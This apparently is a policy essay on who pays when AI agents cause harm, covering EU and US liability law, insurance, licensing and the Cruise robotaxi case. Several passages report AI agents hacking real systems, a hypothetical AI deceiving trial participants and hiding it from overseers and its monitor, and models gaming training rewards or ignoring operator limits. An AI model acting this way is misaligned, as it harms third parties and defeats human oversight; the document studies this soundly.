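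Agency law also fits AI agents badly, because an agency relationship requires both sides to consent, and Gabison and Xian doubt that today's agents truly can. Courts would also have to decide which acts by software count as wrongs. They could ask whether a person who did the same thing would be liable. That test works well when an agent steals passwords, but less well when it makes a mistake that no person would make, such as placing the same order nine thousand times in a minute.

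Neither problem has to stop a court from making the bookkeeping company pay. Vicarious liability is used here to place the cost on the party that set the agent to work, and the court doesn't have to believe that the agent agreed to anything.

### The law in December 2026

The most important new statute is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules and defines "product" to include software. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) notes that the definition covers cloud services and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

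The revised EU Product Liability Directive covers products that firms put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, the starting date many summaries give. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left out that day, but the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed this to "after 8 December". Older products remain under the old rules, though Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification or update may bring one under the new rules.

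Member states had until 9 December to write the Directive into national law. By June, according to Jones Day, only Hungary had done so, and about a third of the member states had published drafts. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that on 4 December Ireland had not published a draft, although its government expected to meet the deadline.

If the photographer lives in the EU, she can claim under the Directive for her family photographs but not for the $80,000 of work, because the Directive covers the loss of data only if the data isn't used for professional purposes. Hugging Face could not claim at all, because only natural persons can. The cup supplier couldn't either, since a lost discount is not among the kinds of damage the Directive covers. Many of the strangers whom business agents are likely to harm are themselves businesses, and they must rely on national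 law. The European Commission had proposed a separate law on AI liability but withdrew the proposal in 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026).

Where the Directive does apply, it favours the victim. The bookkeeping company would probably count as the agent's manufacturer, because the definition includes a company that develops a product for its own use. The developer would be liable for the model as a component, unless the fault lay in how the bookkeeping company designed the agent. If both are liable, the victim can recover the full amount from either, and no contract between them can reduce what she gets. A court will presume a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage, or if the firm fails to hand over relevant evidence. The firm can rebut that presumption. It can also avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific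 knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, a defence that AI developers will surely try.

In Britain, the Law Commission proposed on 8 October 2026 to treat software and AI as products. It is consulting until January 2027, so the law there has not changed.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which became law in October 2025, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). The bookkeeping company therefore can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, or that the developer was more to blame. The photographer still has to prove her case, since the statute removes a defence without creating a new right to sue.

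Courts have so far ruled on what AI systems told people. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for a chatbot that had wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. According to IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business*, the airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which the tribunal called a remarkable submission. The decision binds only the parties. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the argument that users could check the answers for themselves.

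An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer raises harder questions. Courts had largely not yet faced them in October 2026, The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* reports. A Californian non-profit had just sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face under the state's unfair competition law. Two years earlier, Van der Merwe and his co-authors had imagined much the same case, in which a company tests a model's ability to write a computer worm and the worm escapes. They thought the company might well be liable for careless containment. OpenAI's warnings from May onwards would make it harder for OpenAI to claim that it could not have foreseen the attack.

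On 1 October, US Senators Hawley and Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that could make firms civilly and criminally liable when their agents hack into computers. In November, the law firm Dickinson Wright still described it as a proposal.

### When the bill is larger than the firm

No rule can make a firm pay more than it has. A firm that couldn't pay the full damages a court might order is judgment-proof, and its owners can ignore the part they would never have to pay.

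Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion. If the developer has only $20 billion, it expects to pay just 1% of that, or $0.2 billion, in damages. It will therefore refuse to spend $0.5 billion on a precaution that removes the risk, even though the precaution would prevent $1 billion of expected harm.

The developer also has no financial reason to make the disaster smaller unless it can bring the bill below $20 billion. A safeguard that cut the harm from $100 billion to $30 billion would save other people $70 billion, but the developer would be bankrupt either way. It would still gain from measures that make the disaster less likely.

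A developer that investors value at $200 billion might still be unable to pay the $100 billion, because most of its value is expected future profit, much of which might vanish after the catastrophe. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. No AI developer could pay for a disaster as costly as the pandemic.

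Small operators reach the limit much sooner. Suppose the bookkeeping company's carelessness leads to an $80,000 deletion every second year. The expected harm is $40,000 a year, but the company expects to pay only $8,000, because victims trace the loss to it and win in only one case in five. A court could correct for this by awarding five times the loss, but that would be $400,000, and the company is worth $100,000. The photographer may then do better to sue the developer, if she has a claim against it.

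Owners will give even less weight to a disaster if they expect the government to rescue the firm. Trout calls this "charity hazard". If the developer's owners think a bailout has an even chance of saving their $20 billion, their expected loss falls from $0.2 billion to $0.1 billion. A government that regards an AI company as vital may struggle to convince the owners that it won't bail them out.

### Punitive damages for near misses

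Weil proposes charging a firm for the risk of catastrophe while it can still pay. When a system does modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers and the AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is split among the participants, so each receives another $20 million.

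Under existing law, US courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which a victim could rarely prove here. Courts are also reluctant to let punitive damages greatly exceed the compensation, and in Weil's example the punitive damages are 200 times as large. Weil replies that state courts have the power to change these doctrines, and that legislatures could do it sooner.

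A jury would also have to estimate how likely a catastrophe was when none happened, and the whole award depends on that estimate. If the true chance was 0.02%, the right sum is $200 million. Weil accepts that this is a formidable problem, but points out that a regulator has to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, before anything has gone wrong, while a jury knows how the system failed.

A $2 billion award also charges the developer too little, because the developer pays only if a near miss occurs and the victims win. If that happens in one deployment out of ten, the developer expects to pay $0.2 billion for a risk worth $2 billion. For the developer to expect to pay the full $2 billion, the court would have to award $20 billion, which is all the developer in the earlier example has. Weil says that his proposal works poorly if near misses are unlikely, or if the cheapest way to prevent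 small harms does little to prevent large ones.

Near misses may be more common with myopic agents. Weil suggests that the system in his example might have revealed itself early because it had a short time horizon, while a more patient system would have behaved well until it could do something more ambitious. An agent that cares only about today's task has no reason to wait, so its developer should expect more warnings and, under Weil's rule, more liability, though a single day's task can still go catastrophically wrong.

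### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could instead require developers to insure against the harm a dangerous model might do before deploying it. Developers would then pay for the risk up front, through their premiums. Weil supports this too, with more coverage required for more dangerous models.

Suppose the $20 billion developer has to buy $100 billion of liability insurance. With a 1% chance of disaster, a fair premium is $1 billion, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. If the insurer can check whether the developer has taken the $0.5 billion precaution, it can cut the premium almost to zero when the developer has. The developer then saves almost $1 billion by spending $0.5 billion, so it takes the precaution it refused before.

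If the insurer can't check whether the developer takes the precaution, it charges $1 billion either way. The developer then gains nothing from the precaution and no longer has its own $20 billion at risk, so insurance has made it less careful. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss.

Trout argues that insurance reduces harm when two conditions hold. Firms must already be too careless, for example because they cannot pay all the damages they might owe, expect a bailout or are racing for customers. The insurer must also be able to increase their care by more than its cover reduces it. It can do this by basing premiums on each firm's risk, leaving the firm to pay part of any loss, inspecting its work, refusing cover or funding safety research. Insurers have done all this in some industries, but in others they have underpriced risks to win business,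 or encouraged clients to comply only on paper and hide information.

For AI, Trout recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic harm. He would like a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together, and would ban pure captives. A pure captive is an insurer that belongs to the firm it insures, so the premium effectively stays in the firm and nobody independent judges the risk.

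The market is unlikely to provide insurance against AI catastrophes by itself. Trout notes that insurance policies typically exclude such risks, and in October 2025 Friedman described such cover as something that might become available. Insurers have no past AI catastrophes to base a premium on. If an insurer estimates the chance of a disaster at 0.1% when it is really 1%, it will charge $100 million to cover an expected loss of $1 billion, and may be unable to pay if the disaster happens.

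A government could cap the amount a developer has to insure, as the US did for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that speakers at a congressional event in October 2026 discussed something similar for AI. Weil objects that the cap passes the worst risks to the public. He leaves open whether the law suited nuclear power, but points out that governments know how to regulate nuclear plants strictly enough to make them safe, while nobody can yet write rules that would do the same for AI systems of any capability.

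### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman would make the other leading developers pay any damages that the liable developer could not. If the developer with $20 billion caused $100 billion of harm, its rivals would together owe the remaining $80 billion, each in proportion to its own riskiness. He takes the idea from the state funds through which American insurers cover the obligations of an insurer that fails.

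This gives the rivals a reason to intervene. With a 1% chance of disaster, they jointly expect to lose $0.8 billion. The careless developer expects to lose only $0.2 billion, so it wouldn't spend $0.5 billion on the precaution. Its rivals would gain by paying the remaining $0.3 billion, or by pressing it to act. Friedman expects developers to share safety tools, agree on standards and audits, and perhaps set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. He would exempt such agreements from competition law if necessary.

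A developer might take less care if its rivals will pay for the harm it causes. Friedman's main answer is to make the rivals pay only after the responsible firm has exhausted its own money. Its owners would still lose $20 billion, as they do now, so they'd have no less reason to be careful. But he also thinks it might be wise to keep a firm in business if, for example, it was close to a major advance in safety. Such an exception would lead firms to expect a bailout again, funded by their competitors.

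Friedman suggests estimating each developer's riskiness from figures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These are easy to measure, but a developer that spends another $100 million on testing changes none of them, so its share of the bill wouldn't fall. The formula would mainly discourage growth. A better one would have to include how careful each developer is, which rivals and regulators can't easily see.

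The rivals also face a smaller version of the original problem. If four rivals have equal shares, each expects to lose $0.2 billion, and each would prefer the others to pay for the precaution. With only four, they might reach an agreement, but they would have to share secrets with their competitors to know what needs fixing.

Even then the money could run out. If the five developers had $20 billion each, together they could only just cover the $100 billion, and one firm's mistake would bankrupt the whole industry. If a pandemic cost $16 trillion, they could pay about 0.6% of it.

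### Whether large developers would notice

Some sceptics think liability would hardly change how the largest developers behave. A company whose model caused $1 billion of harm would already face angry customers, worried investors and hostile politicians, and the possibility of a lawsuit several years later would add little to that pressure. These sceptics see compulsory insurance as a roundabout form of licensing, because a developer must persuade an insurer that its model is safe enough before releasing it. They think governments would do better to license developers directly.

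The sceptics are partly right about the greatest catastrophes, because a court can take nothing more from the $20 billion developer if the disaster would destroy it anyway. But the fear of ruin doesn't guarantee that the developer is careful enough. However much its owners dread ruin, a 1% chance of losing $20 billion is an expected loss of only $0.2 billion. That fear can't replace near-miss damages or compulsory insurance, which both try to charge the developer earlier, while it still has money.

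Competition also weakens the fear. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, saying that he held back on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that others would build them regardless. A developer that expects a rival to create the same danger anyway may see little point in slowing down.

Liability adds much more when the harm is moderate and falls on strangers. The photographer's loss would never make the news, and the bookkeeping company's clients might never hear about it. Without a right to sue, she has almost no way to affect either firm. Some harms, though, are probably too small for anyone to sue over. Axios describes an Australian user whose AI agent allegedly hacked a gym's booking system to get him into a full class and removed another person from it. A thousand such cases might together do more harm than one deleted account.

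Lawsuits can also uncover what a company knew. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident. If those documents become public, they could help customers and other victims judge the company. But the prospect of disclosure may also discourage firms from investigating their own agents.

DT Next's *Product liability*, an editorial from October 2026, argues that lawsuits forced the makers of cars, aeroplanes, tobacco and opioids to make their products safer or restrict access to them. But Van der Merwe and his co-authors point out that years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and that most cases settle before a court has clarified the law. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, damages due in ten years are worth only about a third of their face value today, and the model that did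 the harm will have been obsolete for most of that time. Weil replies that developers respond to the liability they expect, so a legislature could influence them now by settling the rules in advance.

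## Licences and other permission to operate

A regulator can close a business in a day if the business needs the regulator's permission to operate, while a lawsuit can take ten years. In October 2023, California took a company's driverless taxis off the road 22 days after one of them dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The fines took eight to thirteen months.

### What counts as a licence

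A licence is permission a firm needs before it may do something. An authority grants it only to applicants who meet certain conditions, and can suspend or revoke it. People also use the word loosely for several weaker arrangements, which differ mainly in what a firm loses if it fails to meet the requirements.

| | What the firm has to do | What it loses if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Satisfy an authority before it starts, and go on satisfying it | The right to carry on the business |
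| Certification | Show a certifying body that its product meets a standard | The certificate, and any customers who insist on one |
| Audit | Let someone check its work and report on it | Whatever the report's readers decide to withhold |
| Registration | Tell an authority who it is and what it does | Usually a fine, until it files the form |
| Voluntary pledge | Keep its word | Some of its good name |

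A certificate works as a licence if the law forbids selling a product, such as an aircraft, without it. An audit can have the same force if a regulator shuts down firms that fail it. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) suggest that a US federal body could certify AI developers' safety practices. They think mandatory certification would be politically difficult, and that a cap on liability, like the one for nuclear power, could persuade developers to volunteer. A developer that lost such a certificate would presumably lose the cap but could still sell its model, so the certificate would not be a licence.

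### How the threat of suspension works

If its clients don't mind and strangers can't sue, the bookkeeping company has no financial reason to spend $6,000 a year to stop its agents deleting strangers' data. But if it needs a licence, a regulator can destroy the company's whole $100,000 value by revoking it, just as if every client had left. With a one in ten chance of being caught, the expected loss is again $9,000, which is more than the $6,000 cost of preventing the deletions.

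Most suspensions are temporary, and a short one is a much weaker threat than a permanent one. The company makes $10,000 a year, so losing next year's profit costs it $9,000 in today's money, and a one in ten chance of that is an expected loss of only $900. At that rate of detection, a suspension would have to last more than ten years to make care worthwhile. If the regulator inspected often enough to catch half of all careless years, two years would be enough. This calculation leaves out clients who switch to another bookkeeper for good, which would make even a short suspension more costly.

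A regulator can act before any customer has noticed a problem or been harmed, while a court usually has to wait until the harm has happened. For example, an inspector might find that a company's agents can delete files without anyone's approval, and suspend its licence before a photographer loses her work.

A licence also puts at risk a company's future profits, which a court can't easily collect. A young company may have excellent prospects but little money to pay damages, and a regulator can take away those prospects by closing it. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so the threat of closure is no better matched to a $100 billion disaster than the threat of damages. A regulator can instead stop the firm before such a disaster, which works even if no penalty would deter the firm.

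### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a driverless taxi company about 90% owned by General Motors (GM), needed permission from two authorities in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided whether its cars could drive with nobody at the wheel, and the Public Utilities Commission decided whether they could carry passengers. On 10 August 2023, the commission allowed Cruise and its rival Waymo to run a commercial driverless service in San Francisco (California Public Utilities Commission, *CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares*, 2023).

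Less than eight weeks later, at about 9.30 pm on 2 October, an unknown driver hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

Cruise left the dragging out of its first accounts. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) describes a phone call the next day in which a Cruise employee told a Commission analyst only that the car had stopped on impact and contacted Cruise's remote staff. The Commission asked for video on 5 October. On 11 October the DMV told the Commission that it was trying to get a longer recording. Cruise gave the Commission the full video on 19 October.

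The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, had the full video much sooner. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes a video call with NHTSA on the morning after the crash. Cruise's staff tried to play the recording, but technical trouble kept the part with the dragging from playing, and they didn't mention the dragging in their spoken summary. They sent NHTSA the complete recording that day, but left the dragging out of that day's written report and another a week later. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise first described the dragging in a written report on 3 November.

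By then Cruise had lost its permits. In its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), dated 24 October, the California DMV said it had suspended them because the cars were not safe for the public and Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to satisfy the DMV to get the permits back. It could still test cars with a safety driver, but it could no longer carry passengers in driverless cars, because its permission to do so depended on the DMV's permit. Also on 24 October, Cruise claimed in a blog post that it had "proactively shared" the full video with its regulators, which the Commission called misleading.

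Cruise then halted its driverless cars nationwide and, Newsday reports, recalled all 950 of them for a software update. Three more authorities penalised it over the following year.

| Authority | Date | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV | 24 October 2023 | Suspension of driverless permits | Unsafe cars, misrepresented safety information |
| Public Utilities Commission | 20 June 2024 | $112,500 | Withheld information, misleading public comments |
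| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million, and at least two years of extra reporting | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Attorney | November 2024 | $500,000, and a three-year agreement in place of prosecution | A false report to a federal investigation |

Cruise first offered to pay the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000. A Commission judge asked why the company should not pay $112,500 or more, and Cruise later agreed to pay $112,500. Claims Journal (2024) explains this sum as $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information.

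The three fines came to about $2.1 million. Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) reports that GM had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016, so the fines alone can't have mattered much to GM. Losing the permits was far more serious. Fox Business' *GM's robotaxi unit Cruise offers money to settle California crash probe* reports that Cruise had dismissed nine executives and cut 24% of its staff by the time it was negotiating with the Commission.

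It is less clear that the suspension ended Cruise's robotaxi business. On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the robotaxis and expected to save more than $1 billion a year by restructuring Cruise. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, but not the suspension. Cruise had already been losing money. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* notes that Waymo was expanding into more cities at the time, so California's permit system had not made the business impossible. The suspension may have taken time that Cruise needed to keep up with Waymo, but GM might have stopped funding the robotaxis even without it.

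The woman under the car was not Cruise's customer, so Cruise's passengers might well have kept riding. But Cruise needed a permit to operate, which made injuring a stranger expensive for the company regardless of what its passengers thought.

Cruise could not guarantee that its cars would recognise a person trapped underneath, but it could decide what to tell its regulators and whether to keep the cars on the road. All three fines were for what it had told people. A licence can therefore influence how honestly a firm reports what its machines did and when it withdraws them, even if the firm has imperfect control over the machines themselves.

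The threat of suspension did not make Cruise honest at first. Fear of losing a new permit may even have led Cruise to leave out the dragging, just as fear of being sued can discourage a firm from investigating its own agents. NHTSA found the omission by watching a video it had requested from Cruise. Without the power to demand evidence, regulators would have had to rely on Cruise's description.

### From a taxi to an agent

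A general-purpose agent would be harder to license than a driverless taxi, which does one job in one place and which everyone agrees shouldn't hit people. The agent might order paper cups and then edit a database, so a licensing authority would have to decide which of thousands of possible tasks to test and what counts as passing.

Cruise was also both developer and operator, so one suspension covered the software and the whole fleet. If an agent built on Claude misbehaves at the café chain, a regulator must choose whether to suspend Anthropic, the chain or only that use of Claude. Suspending Anthropic would stop thousands of careful operators, while suspending only the chain would leave the same fault in other operators' agents. If a developer has published its model's weights, a suspension cannot retrieve the copies.

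In the Cruise case, the DMV banned driving without a person in the car but still allowed tests with a safety driver. A partial ban like this might work well for AI agents too. A regulator could let an agent draft emails and orders but require a person to approve each one before it goes out.

### Rules for AI at the end of 2026

The European Union has gone furthest towards a licence. A developer can release a general-purpose model without the European Commission's approval, but the Commission can take the model off the market afterwards. The difference from a licence matters most when the evidence is unclear, because the public can use the model while the Commission decides, whereas a licensing authority would make the developer wait.

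Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a developer that earns $20 billion a year, a quarter of it in Europe, a 3% fine would cost $600 million once, but losing access to Europe would cost $5 billion in revenue every year.

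So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Its first formal requests went out on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, but on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set, on safety, security and outside evaluation, reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A developer risks a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and the Commission can evaluate a model itself if the answers aren't enough.

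The Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026), but it does not appear to have restricted or recalled any model by early December. Many operators have more time to prepare because stricter rules for AI in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring will not apply until 2 December 2027 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

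New York's RAISE Act is closer to registration than to licensing. WXXI News reported in October that developers would have to register from November, but the Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so it has not yet been enforced.

Two California bills show what certification and auditing might look like. In its 2025 form, SB 813 proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify AI models and giving certified developers a defence if sued over an injury. AB 1405, also in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency that accepted complaints about them. Neither version would let the state take a dangerous model off the market. A developer without a certificate could still sell its model, and a complaint about an auditor would not stop the developer it had audited.

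The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary pledge that no court can enforce. The Associated Press reported that leading technology companies had signed up to "self-police", and the terms cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that broke the pledge would keep the right to sell its models, though it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, which could matter a good deal if it sells to the government.

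### Would anyone suspend a popular model?

Few people depended on Cruise, since a stranded passenger could take another taxi. Suppose 20,000 businesses rely on one AI model, and each would lose $2,000 for every week without it, or $40 million a week in total. If the regulator thinks leaving the model running risks $10 million of harm a week, suspending it would do more damage than it prevents. The developer can work this out too, so it won't take the threat of suspension seriously.

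A developer can make itself harder to suspend by becoming more popular. Kierans and colleagues note that EU law treats availability to at least 10,000 registered business users as one reason to put a model in the most closely regulated category. Those businesses would have reason to object if the Commission withdrew the model.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the European Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier, who said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". He was answering a question about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, and Cornelißen thinks the Commission had not mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents before. But since Regnier spoke of "extreme cases", a developer could reasonably conclude that it would not lose access to the European market for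 ordinary carelessness.

The threat of a smaller penalty may be more credible. If the regulator only required a person to approve the model's riskiest actions, and this cost the 20,000 businesses $4 million a week, the requirement would be worth imposing to avoid $10 million of harm. A regulator could also block a new version while leaving the old one on sale, or stop the developer from taking new customers. These measures hurt the developer without cutting off existing users.

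Under one California provision, the Public Utilities Commission can fine a permit holder up to $7,500 instead of suspending the permit. A regulator afraid of causing disruption will be inclined to choose the fine, even when it is too small to change what a large company does.

Governments sometimes accept the disruption, as the US government did with the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That order was not a response to carelessness, so it is weak evidence of how the government would treat a careless developer. But it shows that having many customers doesn't fully protect a model.

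### Incumbents, and firms that go elsewhere

Another objection is that licences protect companies that are already large. If meeting the conditions costs $10 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $50 million in revenue spends 20%. The start-up may never open, which would leave customers with higher prices and less choice.

Kierans and colleagues offer aviation as a counterexample. Makers of aircraft software must document their work throughout its life so that authorities can audit it. They think this has helped innovation because companies know more clearly what they could be liable for. That may be true of established manufacturers, but it doesn't account for any smaller ones that never entered the market. Applying the conditions only to the most powerful models would spare most start-ups, but not those hoping to build such models.

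A licence keeps rivals out, which adds to the price premium that Klein and Leffler think keeps a firm honest, so the holder has more to lose from suspension. But it also leaves customers with fewer alternatives, which makes the regulator more reluctant to suspend anyone.

Firms might also try to escape the rules by moving to a country with weaker ones. This is harder if the law applies wherever a firm sells its product. Cruise could not have escaped California's rules by moving its head office to Texas, because its taxis would still have driven in San Francisco. An American developer that wants European customers has to follow European law.

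A law that controls only sales doesn't cover a developer's internal use of its models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation inside OpenAI, so a ban on selling the model would not have prevented the break-in. A licence would also have to cover training and testing. A developer could avoid such a licence by moving its research abroad, though it would lose some staff and computing power. The country it left would still be exposed to any agents that escaped.

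### Acting before the harm

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main liability rule for AI developers, but he does not think liability is enough. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature, because people understood AI safety poorly and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, and that the US should build on tort law instead. By 2026 he still thought people understood AI safety poorly, but dangerous capabilities were emerging, and he considered it urgent to regulate before harm occurred.

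He argues, in part, that liability discourages developers from investigating risks and can't make them pay more than they have. He adds that a developer facing ruin may become more reckless. Suppose a developer has $20 billion and is sure to lose a lawsuit for $25 billion. If it does nothing, its owners will be left with nothing. It could instead release an untested agent that has a 20% chance of earning $10 billion and an 80% chance of doing another $10 billion of harm. If the gamble succeeds, the owners keep $5 billion after paying the damages, so its expected value to them is $1 billion. The expected harm to other people is $8 billion. More liability would not deter the owners, since they have nothing left to lose, but a regulator could forbid the release.

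Ramakrishnan wants a duty to investigate and independent checks, but he does not insist on licences. He and Dean Ball have described forms these could take, from disclosure rules to the close government involvement found in nuclear power.

Weil's objection that nobody can yet write adequate safety rules for AI counts against licensing too. A developer could satisfy every condition of its licence and still release a dangerous agent. Strict liability would at least give the developer a reason to look for dangers the rules don't cover.

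Evidence from the nuclear industry gives some support to this worry. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that, in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, formal compliance procedures allowed serious safety problems to persist while people overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge".

Weil's objection is strongest against a licence with a fixed list of tests. It is weaker against a duty to investigate, because the regulator doesn't need to know in advance what the developer will find. A government could impose that duty first and use the results to decide what a licence should require. In the meantime, it would still need the power to stop a release if the developer found something alarming.

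## How far the firm can control its agents

A developer that finds something alarming in its model may not know how to remove it. The condition for when care pays left out this problem, because it assumed that a firm that spent *c* on care had no lapses. In practice, owners who fear for the firm's reputation can only put pressure on its managers, who direct the staff who train the model. The model then runs as an agent in situations that these people may not have foreseen. The owners' aims can be distorted at each step.

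### Owners and managers

In 1989 the economists Holmström and Tirole observed that nobody had worked out how shareholders' interest in a good reputation is passed on to the people below them. Noe, Rebello and Rietz (2025) try to explain this with a model in a preliminary draft, *Firm reputation and agency*. As in their earlier work, a hired manager can secretly use a cheaper method that sometimes produces bad goods, though some firms are always trustworthy. Customers pay what they expect the product to be worth. The owner controls only how the manager is paid, and pay that keeps him honest is expensive.

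If customers can't see how the manager is paid, delegation does little harm. When the firm has a long future, its owner needs no more trust from customers to maintain its reputation than she would if she ran it herself.

Letting customers see the manager's pay can make things worse. Only a firm whose manager might cheat needs to pay him not to, so an owner with inside knowledge of the firm reveals her doubts if she introduces such pay. She would rather hide those doubts, which gives her a reason not to introduce it. In the model, a long-lived firm of this kind can't sustain a good reputation.

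The result is different if an outside institution controls the firm, such as an investment company with shares in thousands of firms. The institution has no private information to reveal, so customers learn from its choice of pay only that the firm's manager now has a reason to behave well, and they immediately pay more for the product. But the institution will take on this expense only if customers distrust the firm to begin with.

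A founder-controlled developer is closer to the insider case. If it tied executives' bonuses to how rarely its agents misbehaved, customers might wonder whether the founders knew of a problem. This assumes that customers look at bonuses and interpret them correctly, as large corporate buyers might. The cup supplier surely doesn't read the café chain's pay policy, so the chain's owners can reward honest managers without alarming him.

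### Managers, training staff and the model

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Environments are exercises that developers use to train agents, each of which sets a task and rewards success. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use for longer than they should have.

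In April the company froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, including broken tasks and tasks an agent could win by cheating, and put those environments back only after fixing them.

A firm can produce faulty environments even if none of its leaders wanted them. If managers can easily count the environments a team delivers but not the flaws it misses, staff will tend to prioritize delivery over finding flaws.

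Even careful staff can teach a model the wrong behaviour, because it learns from what they reward rather than what they intend. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model was also adding too many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and changed the training environments.

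Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty environments to see how much they matter. In simulations, this model would take a long series of potentially harmful actions to succeed at its task. The same model before that training misbehaved less, as did several of the company's public models. A developer therefore has considerable influence over its model through its choice of training environments. But the experiment used a high concentration of faulty environments, so it doesn't show how much harm a few of them do in ordinary training.

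The developer may also fail to find the cause of a fault. In a later assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests, Anthropic (2026) was most worried by Claude Mythos 5, which kept explaining away signs that its targets were real. The company found similar reasoning in training records, but this reasoning had not become more common as training went on, and the company found no single cause. More training aimed at good conduct did reduce the reasoning, so a developer can sometimes improve a model's behaviour without understanding why it was bad.

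### The model and the running agent

An agent's behaviour also depends on the people who run it. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, describes a hacking exercise that AISI set agents in July. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so these counts are not failure rates. AISI found no evidence of real harm, partly because a member of the public refused to accept malicious code from an agent.

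AISI counts its own choices among the causes. It gave the agents open access to the internet, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and did not monitor the exercise live. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that they needed that instruction. Mistakes in the task description also led some agents to think that there was no permitted solution. But the fault was not entirely AISI's, because agents overstepped in some runs even when they had the right instructions.

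Clear limits from an operator restrain some models more than others. In Anthropic's experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue an attack when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Mythos 5 stopped only when they gave it unmistakable evidence that it was on the real internet. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in later AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets after being told that anything not on a list was off limits.

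### Who can do what

Four levers let firms influence what agents do, and the developer and the operator usually hold different parts of each.

| | Developer | Operator |
|---|---|---|
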